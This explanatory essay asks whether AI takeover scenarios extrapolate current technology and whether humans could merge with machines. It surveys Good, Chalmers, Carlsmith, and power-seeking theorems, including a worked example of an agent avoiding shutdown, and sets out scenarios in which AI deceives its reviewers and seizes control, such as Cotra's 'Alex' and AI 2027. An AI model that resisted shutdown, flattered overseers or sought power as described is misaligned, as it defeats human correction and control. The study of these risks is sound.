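# Do machine takeover scenarios extrapolate current technology, and could humans merge with machines instead?

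## The objection to takeover fears and what it claims

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. Some writers argue in general terms that a takeover is likely. Others write takeover scenarios, which describe specific sequences of events that end with machines in control. A common objection is that both groups project today's machines forward but assume that everything else, including people, will stay the same.

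The clearest statement of this objection comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and its successor from 1997 to 2007 and started several robot companies, including iRobot. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. A month later he published an adapted version in MIT Technology Review, in which he attributed the mistaken predictions to seven errors. People overrate a new technology in the short run and underrate it in the long run. They credit machines they do not understand with unlimited powers. When a machine does one task, they assume it is as competent as a person who can do that task. They let broad words such as "learning" hide how narrow an achievement was. They expect exponential growth to continue, and they picture the future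 as the present plus one new device. They also forget how slowly industry replaces its equipment.

The objection to takeover fears draws mainly on two of these errors, those about exponential growth and about picturing the future as the present plus one new device.

### The iPod and the newspaper

Brooks calls the first "exponentialism". A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The famous example is Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a microchip would double every year. Brooks grants that the pattern held for fifty years, though the doubling time stretched from one year to more than two. He thinks it held because digital circuits have a property that most things people chart lack. A circuit only has to register whether a charge is present or absent, and the answer stays clear as the parts shrink, until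 they contain so few electrons that quantum effects take over.

Brooks's example of a failed exponential is Apple's iPod music player. For $400 or less, a buyer could get 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Brooks was raising money for more than ninety research groups at the time, and he used to show sponsors these figures, extend them a few years, and ask what people would do with all that memory in their pockets. Doubling every year after 2007 would have given about 160,000 gigabytes (160 × 2<sup>10</sup>) by 2017, but the top iPhone that year held 256 gigabytes and cost far more than $400.

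Brooks's projection is a little steeper than his data. The table shows four doublings in five years, or one every fifteen months, which would give about 41,000 gigabytes in 2017. That is still 160 times too high, so his point still holds. But a small change in the assumed doubling time changed the answer by a factor of four, and anyone who extends such a curve, in either direction, faces the same hazard.

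Brooks allows that exponential growth can stop when it reaches a physical limit or when people no longer have an economic reason to pay for the next doubling. Microchips were approaching a physical limit, but iPod storage stopped growing because 160 gigabytes was already enough for any reasonable person's music, photos and videos. The iPod example therefore shows that demand had been met, and is little evidence that the technology had reached its limit. Anyone who applies it to AI needs to say which of the two causes they expect, and when.

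Brooks applied it to AI in 2017. He wrote that the jump in performance from deep learning (training artificial neural networks with many layers) had taken thirty years to develop and was an isolated event. Others might follow, he argued, but no law fixed how often. He made the same complaint to TechCrunch (2024) about people who saw how good ChatGPT 4 was and imagined versions 5, 6 and 7 from there. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2, released on 17 November 2026 according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so a debate that relied mostly on analogy in 2024 can now draw on measurements.

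The second error comes from science fiction films, many of which, Brooks observes, add a single novelty to the present-day world. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man who then picks up a printed newspaper. He has no tablet, podcast, or "direct neural connection to the Internet". Brooks thinks that pessimists who predict that AI will get out of control and kill people are "similarly imagination-challenged". He argues that if engineers ever learn to build such machines, the world will already have changed a great deal. People will have adapted their environment to the technology and the technology to themselves, and they will have had warning from many lesser machines along the way.

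Brooks's essay can be read as claiming either that AI will not take over or, more weakly, that it will not take us by surprise. Near the start, he lists an AI with values different from ours that might try to destroy us among the "things that are not going to happen", which supports the stronger reading. The passage about films ends with the weaker claim that there may be challenges, but they will not be sudden and unexpected. Elsewhere he writes that the long-term prospects of AI are probably being underestimated. The weaker claim is compatible with a gradual takeover that people could watch happen and still fail to stop. Readers who quote the essay against takeover fears usually need the stronger claim, but most of its argument supports the weaker one.

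Parts of the essay are out of date. In 2017 Brooks wrote that software able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering what shape a Frisbee is, or whether a three-month-old can play. Language models can now answer such questions. Brooks has partly acknowledged the change. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that it is a surprise the models work as well as they do, and that their fluency now makes it tempting to repeat the old errors about competence and magic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that he expected some big new thing in AI no earlier than 2023, but had no idea it would be language models.

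Brooks has not withdrawn the objection. In the scorecard he judges that the dated forecasts he made in 2018, which many readers took for pessimism, have turned out a little too optimistic. They covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. Many of them concern how soon a product reaches large numbers of users, so they are better evidence about deployment than about what a system can do in the laboratory. In August 2026 he restated his position in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, arguing that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each move at their own speed, and that bad predictions come from confusing them. A reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that the reader was making the mistake of thinking that this time is different, as everyone in his historical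 examples had.

### Three things that "extrapolating" can mean

Two of Brooks's complaints conflict. He says that pessimists project present trends too far, but also that they describe a machine so unlike anything known that no claim about it can be tested. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not guess that it needs recharging and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks says that arguments about the end of the world treat future AI the same way, as "powerful without limit". He may be right, but a machine that resembles nothing we have is hardly an extrapolation of what we have. The charge of "extrapolating current technology" therefore has to be split into separate claims before anyone can test it.

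Many takeover scenarios involve a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In some of them, it emerges from an intelligence explosion, the accelerating progress that results when AI systems improve AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

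A writer who wants to get from these systems to a takeover can lean on the present in three separate ways.

The assumption about kind is that developers will build the dangerous machines by scaling up today's methods. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model with the present recipe and vastly more computing power. Chips improve slowly and funding runs out twice, so the work takes sixty years, during which governments, the economy and the human body all change considerably. The system still takes control. This scenario relies heavily on the assumption about kind, but it doesn't assume that progress continues at its present speed or that the rest of the world stays the same.

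The assumption about rate is that a measured trend will continue at its present speed. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. At that pace, a time horizon of one working day would double six times in two years, growing 64-fold to about three months. A forecaster can make this calculation without any view on what kind of machine will do the task, and while expecting laws and businesses to change beyond recognition in the meantime.

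The assumption about surroundings is that people, institutions and other technologies stay much as they are while AI advances. *Bicentennial Man* makes only this assumption. The film keeps the newspaper from the present, but the robot in its kitchen is neither a scaled-up version of a machine that existed when the film was made nor a projection from a trend.

An objection can also dispute just one part of a takeover scenario, as the writer Ramez Naam does with the rate of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the METR chart and the scenario *AI 2027*, which projects a very rapid takeoff, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those projections implied. If he is right, the projected dates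 should be later. The finding would not show that today's methods can never produce a dangerous machine, and it has no bearing on whether the world will be ready for one.

The assumptions are separate, but they interact, which creates a difficulty for Brooks. He writes in the August post that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread at scale, and that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy each needed over fifty years of continuous deployment. If very capable machines arrived in five years, a world changing at those speeds would still look much as it does now, and a scenario that left the surroundings unchanged would be nearly right. Brooks avoids this difficulty because he expects the machines to be slow in coming as well. A reader who rejects his view of the rate therefore cannot simply accept his complaint about the surroundings.

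Some evidence suggests that real disputes about AI risk depend on premises of this sort. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a set of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, agree about the present state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They differ on how fast capability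 will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's case depends partly on a claim about surroundings, that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter does.

The same analysis gives a reason to look hardest at what scenario writers leave out. Across all topics, speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts outright but left roughly a third of their causal premises unstated. The exact figures deserve some caution because the speakers were all guests on one podcast and software did most of the reading. Readers can easily find and attack a trend line, but writers may never state the premise that parliaments, armies and human brains will carry on as before.

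### People will change too

The missing neural connection at Brooks's breakfast table leads to the second half of the objection, which is that people will change too if machines do. A scenario that pits future AI against today's humans is therefore wrong about the humans.

Human enhancement means raising human abilities above the normal range by genetic, medical or electronic methods. Merger means a lasting union of human and machine in which both contribute to one agent's thought or action. Either can happen without the other. A drug that gave people far better memories than anyone has now would be enhancement without merger. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by thought is a modest merger without enhancement, because it restores an ability that most people already have.

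People who raise this half of the objection also use it to make different claims. Some hope that enhanced or merged humans could keep pace with the machines and so prevent a takeover. Others expect the line between humans and machines to disappear, as Brooks did in 2000 when he predicted that no separate "us" would remain for machines to take over from. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, because it denies that there would be two sides to compete.

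Both halves of the objection need forecasts of their own. Anyone who says that people will merge with machines in time to matter is assuming a rate of progress in implants, genetics or brain emulation (a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does), and has to compare that rate with the speed of AI progress. Brooks's warnings about exponentials and slow deployment apply to brain implants at least as much as to chatbots. The next sections test the first half of the objection against the takeover arguments and the forecasting record, and the second half against the state of these technologies.

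## What kind of machine the takeover arguments assume

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), when a large computer filled a room. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

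This reasoning does not extrapolate from the computers of 1965. Good wrote that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons might store meanings and memories. He expected the machine to require a new idea, not just a bigger version of an existing computer. He wrongly predicted that it would exist by 2000, but his argument does not depend on that date.

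### From human-level AI to superintelligence

David Chalmers (2010), a philosopher of mind, broke Good's argument into steps in *The Singularity*, so that a doubter would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of that. Each premise assumes that no nuclear war, loss of interest, deliberate ban or other obstacle intervenes.

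For the first premise, Chalmers argued from brain emulation. He held that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and that we would not notice because intelligent observers exist only on planets that had that luck. In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Neither argument depends on any AI system that existed when he wrote.

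The second premise does put a condition on the technology. Chalmers supposed that developers will reach AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at it. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Hand-written programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution are probably extendible, because engineers can nearly always improve them. Chalmers told one critic that he needs only a little extendibility, enough to get from AI to AI+.

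Machine learning, which produced today's language models, meets this condition, but so could many methods not yet invented. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end can still accept the premise. To reject it, they would also have to believe that whatever replaces language models will be very hard to improve.

Chalmers also rejected the inference that Brooks attributes to takeover writers. He wrote that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide here", because the main obstacle was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He contrasted his view with a 1996 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI takeover, extended hardware trends and predicted a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky afterwards marked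 the essay obsolete. So at least one takeover theorist has made the mistake Brooks complains of, but Good's argument does not depend on it.

Yudkowsky's essay relied on a companion argument, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had put forward in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). This argument does extrapolate a trend in chips, though the laws of physics would eventually stop the speedup. Chalmers pointed out that the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, since machines could become much more intelligent without becoming faster, or the other way round.

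Under Chalmers's definitions, people who merge with machines could themselves start the intelligence explosion. He counted a person with a computing implant as artificial for the purposes of the argument, so a sufficiently improved person of this sort would be AI+. He suspected that a system with a biological core would be at best the first stage of the explosion, because biological processes are slow and the brain's architecture may limit what such a system can think.

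### Does growth have to continue?

The third premise is the most vulnerable. It requires a more intelligent system to be correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. He named diminishing returns as one way it could fail. The philosopher David Thorstad develops that objection at length, arguing that researchers find the easy ideas first, that progress is limited by its slowest input, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced much smaller improvements in performance. Growth that starts fast will therefore probably slow down well before it reaches superintelligence.

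One reply is that how far intelligence grows depends on how fast returns diminish. In Chalmers's own example of failure, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If that pattern continues, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. If each percentage gain is instead 95% as large as the one before, the limit is about seven times the first machine's intelligence, and at 99% it is about 17,000 times. If the gain stays at 10%, a hundredfold increase, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for superintelligence, takes 49 generations.

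These figures are arithmetic rather than forecasts, since nobody has a scale on which one machine could be 10% more intelligent than another. But they show that both sides need to estimate how quickly returns fall. Chalmers allows his premise to be restricted to a limited number of steps, so growth need not continue forever. Thorstad's argument requires only that growth fade before it has gone very far. Diminishing returns would slow an entirely new kind of machine just as they would a scaled-up language model.

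Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, replacing intelligence with two abilities. The first improves itself, as programming does, because better programmers can build systems that program better. The second is one that people care about for its own sake, such as doing science or taking over the world. An explosion in the first brings an explosion in the second only if the two rise together, which Chalmers says is far from trivial. The gap METR found between models' coding and their judgement could stop the second from rising with the first.

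### Why different machines might all want power

A superintelligence might not want to control anyone. The usual argument that it would is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being switched off and try to acquire more resources, because both would help it play chess. He claimed that such drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design.

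Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience, gave a similar list of convergent means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The book considers several routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation and biological enhancement, so his argument is not tied to one technology either.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for simplified environments. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define the agent's power at a state as, roughly, the average reward it could obtain from there across a wide range of possible reward functions.

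In a small decision tree, for example, the agent either lets its operators switch it off permanently or stays on and then settles in room A or room B.

```
Start ──┬── switched off ────────── Off
        │
        └── stays on ──┬─────────── Room A
                       │
                       └─────────── Room B
```

Suppose that only the final state matters, and assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings in every possible order.

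| Reward for Off | Reward for Room A | Reward for Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, even though the agent gets no reward for survival itself. Staying on leaves two endings available and switching off leaves only one, so the highest reward is more likely to require staying on. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99% of cases. Staying on also gives the agent more power. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's expected reward is ½ if it switches off and ⅔ if it stays on, because staying on lets it choose the better of two rewards.

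Turner and colleagues replaced counting by hand with a symmetry argument. Suppose one branch of a tree contains a copy of another branch, plus something more. If a reward function favours the smaller branch, swapping the rewards between the matching states produces a reward function that favours the larger one. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, those that favour the smaller branch can never outnumber those that favour the larger. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes in one final state, so most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

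The proof holds for any machine that behaves optimally, however its developers built it. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies rarely behave optimally in complicated environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. Developers also usually try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. The result depends on how far ahead the agent plans, since an agent that maximizes only the reward at its next step has no general tendency to prefer the branch with more options. The paper also gives no formal account of when keeping one's own options open leads to taking options away from others.

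In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal and considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. But Alexander Turner, the lead author of both papers, later came to oppose using such results to predict what trained systems will do. He argues that in modern training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network's parameters, and the finished network need not pursue it as a goal. He also thinks that we can learn little about which function training will find by counting the possible ones. There are far more functions that memorise the training examples and fail on everything else than functions that generalise correctly, yet neural networks routinely generalise.

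If Turner is right, the theorem's conclusion about optimal agents cannot be extended to today's networks without further evidence about how training works. He still worries about people who deliberately turn AI models into autonomous agents and give them large projects.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith broke the case for worrying about an existential catastrophe from AI into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's long-term future could go. Carlsmith wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk.

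The dangerous systems in his argument have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand what would follow if they gained power over people. Carlsmith put no constraint on the algorithm. Such a system need not maximise a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) or keep learning after its release, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

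Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Dependence on the kind of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | Slight in the definition, greater in the forecast |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | Moderate: specialised tools might do the work instead |
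| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% | Strong |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Moderate: it depends on their abilities and how far ahead they plan |
| This will end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | Slight: speed and human responses matter more |
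| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Almost none |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He warned against trusting the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

The third premise depends most on the kind of machine. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a powerful planner with no tendency to seek power in unintended ways, especially with methods like current machine learning. With these methods, developers search for a system that scores well on something they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives it acquires. A method that let them choose those objectives directly would weaken the premise. If it cut the premise's probability from 40% to 10% and the other probabilities stayed the same, the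 final figure would fall from about 5% to about 1.3%. These lower figures are illustrative, not Carlsmith's estimates, and a new method could also raise the final figure.

The first premise depends less directly on present technology. Its 65% estimate draws on several forecasts, including one by Ajeya Cotra, also a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that combined estimates about the human brain with scaling trends in machine learning. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own numbers, and a reader who distrusts those trends can do so here without changing the rest of the argument. He also says the main arguments do not depend on when the systems arrive.

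Carlsmith doesn't assume that society stays the same either. He expected early failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he gave those responses as reasons to doubt the later premises. His definition of advanced ability refers to power in today's world, but he noted that the abilities that confer power can change as society and technology do.

### The critic's extrapolation

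Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend heavily on instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders have established only a weak version, that power would help agents achieve many different goals. Agents may not pursue everything that would help them, and even those that do pursue power may stop far short of permanently disempowering humanity, which Carlsmith's argument requires. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he had already questioned how much the formal theorems prove.

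Defenders reply that machines may lack such scruples because developers cannot specify good goals precisely, or because goals learned in training go wrong in new situations. Both problems have occurred. A simulated agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but no known example comes close to the scale that a takeover requires, and many come from very simple systems.

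He thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about badly specified goals, imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence with this sole aim and asked whether it would do the same. It answered no and gave moral reasons.

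In this exchange Thorstad, the critic of takeover fears, is the one who extrapolates from current technology. His evidence is much less relevant if dangerous systems will not descend from language models. Even for language models it is limited, because an answer in a conversation shows that a model can identify the right choice, not that it would make that choice when another would serve its objective better. Carlsmith similarly argues that a system programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win if it became more intelligent, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "right" and "good". Thorstad's demand for evidence is still fair, because anyone who predicts failures far larger than any on record should explain why they would grow so much.

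### Scenarios that name a machine

General takeover arguments can leave the kind of machine unspecified, but a scenario writer has to choose one. Several influential writers have chosen machines built with methods close to today's.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), did so openly in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016). He asked what would happen if developers reached human-level AI by scaling up known techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He treated this as a possibility researchers should prepare for.

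Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes how control could then be lost. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure, so institutions come to pursue the measurements at the expense of what they were meant to track. A police force might, for example, reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. Training may also produce systems that seek influence, because behaving well during training is a good way to gain it. People rely on these systems more and more, until a shock such as a war makes many of them fail together. The scenario relies on the assumption about kind, but it does not require a sudden leap in ability, and the surrounding economy is transformed too.

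*Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (Cotra, 2022) describes an imaginary company that trains a neural network, Alex, on a wide range of tasks and rewards it when human reviewers approve of the results. Cotra explicitly assumes that this recipe, which resembles the training of current language models, is enough to produce an AI that can automate research, and that companies race ahead with only basic efforts at safety. Alex learns that it sometimes gets more reward by telling reviewers what they want to hear than by being honest. The company then runs many copies of Alex to do research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow, and the copies gain more by taking control than by continuing to please their reviewers. Cotra's conclusion that takeover is likely depends on all these assumptions.

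*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, tells a similar story with dates. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, builds language-model agents that automate first its programming and then its research. Much of the timing comes from a separate forecasting model. In 2027 the agents help find new techniques that change the machines themselves, including one that lets a model pass information to itself in long lists of numbers instead of written words. In the darker of the two endings, a misaligned descendant of these systems takes control and later kills nearly everyone. *AI 2027* assumes that today's methods are good enough to begin this process, but not that they will still be in use when it ends.

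In "Foom & Doom" (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain algorithms might inform AI, argues that language models will not scale to superintelligence. He instead expects the danger to come from a more brain-like kind of AI, built around a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet. He thinks that once a version of it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps thirty person-years of further research or less. A small group might do that work without much computing power or public warning.

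Brooks expects less capable machines to give people time to adapt, but if Byrnes is right, today's machines are the wrong kind, and experience with them may prepare people poorly. Byrnes's prediction is also harder to test than a claim about language models, because it rests on a method nobody has demonstrated.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their central reason is that developers "grow" modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has acquired. They include a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control, but they present it as one possible route to extinction and say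 that the timing is hard to predict. They want governments to halt work toward superintelligence, and they suggest that people with augmented intelligence might one day solve the problem.

The table compares these positions by the three assumptions.

| Argument or scenario | Kind: today's methods, enlarged | Rate: a trend continues | Surroundings: the rest stays much the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No | Not discussed |
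| Chalmers | No, any extendible method | No, the timescale is centuries | Largely unstated, though wars and bans could stop it |
| Carlsmith | Partly, mainly in the third premise | Partly, in the 65% forecast | Partly: power as it works today, but institutions respond |
| Christiano | Yes, as a case to prepare for | No | No, the economy changes greatly |
| Cotra | Yes, as a stated assumption | Partly, progress is rapid | Partly: companies race and safety efforts stay basic |
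| *AI 2027* | Yes at the start, less so later | Yes | Partly: politics reacts, but people have little time to change |
| Byrnes | No | No | Largely, because the change is sudden |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, as a condition | No | Mostly in the story, but the conclusion does not rest on it |

The objection that future machines may be of a different kind therefore works against only some of these writers. If today's methods stall, Cotra's scenario fails as she wrote it, the opening of *AI 2027* fails, and Yudkowsky and Soares's condition may never be met. Good's and Chalmers's arguments are unaffected. Carlsmith would have to reconsider his third premise, and could revise it in either direction. A change of method would also remove some of the reassuring evidence, because how GPT-4o answered Thorstad is no reassurance about machines that are nothing like it.

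The arguments that avoid the objection do so by specifying what a machine can do but not how it is built. This makes them hard to test before such a machine exists, which was Brooks's other complaint.

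## Extending a trend line: the mathematics and the record

A forecaster who extends a trend commits to numbers and dates, so the assumed rate of change is easier to check than claims about machines that nobody has built. AI forecasters extend METR's time horizon more often than any other trend. How METR constructs it explains much of what can go wrong with a projection, and older forecasts of technology and population show how such projections turn out.

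### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times skilled professionals, whom it pays to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

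The people METR timed started each task without prior context, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so METR's figures probably overstate how long the same work takes in an ordinary job.

METR then runs an AI model on each task six times and records how often it succeeds. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to the decline. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve can be written as

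```
probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

where *b* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is ½ whatever the value of *b*, and that is how METR finds the 50% point. Suppose *b* is 1, so that the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours then has even odds on a 16-hour task, odds of 2 to 1 on an eight-hour task and 4 to 1 on a four-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so the same model has an 80% time horizon of only four hours.

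A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. It always failed on another third, and its results on the rest varied from run to run.

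### From measurements to a date

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To get a doubling time, a forecaster takes the base-2 logarithm of each time horizon, so that every doubling adds one and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and dividing one by the slope gives the doubling time in days.

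Two models illustrate how to calculate a doubling time. In a revision published in January, METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 273 days later, at 320 minutes. That is a 5.3-fold increase, or 2.4 doublings, which works out to one doubling every 113 days.

METR fits its line to many models instead of two, and the doubling time depends on where the line starts. The table uses METR's three doubling times to project how long the time horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, a working month. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings.

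| Data used for the line | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 days |
| Models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 443 days |
| Models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days |

The fastest and slowest projections differ by a year, although they use the same method and overlapping data. Including the older models makes the forecast worse if progress sped up in 2024, but leaving them out discards most of the evidence if it didn't.

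The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. For the January revision, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. Although the models had not changed, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on those 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models progressed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024. A trend line that includes those years may be too steep for the longer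 tasks that matter now, even if it fits the data well.

### The top of the scale

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were rated at eight hours or longer for a person, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It relied on estimates of how long the other 26 would take.

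Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. That interval spans more than 3.6 doublings, so the uncertainty in the estimate was larger than the entire increase projected in the table above. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that its tasks were nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

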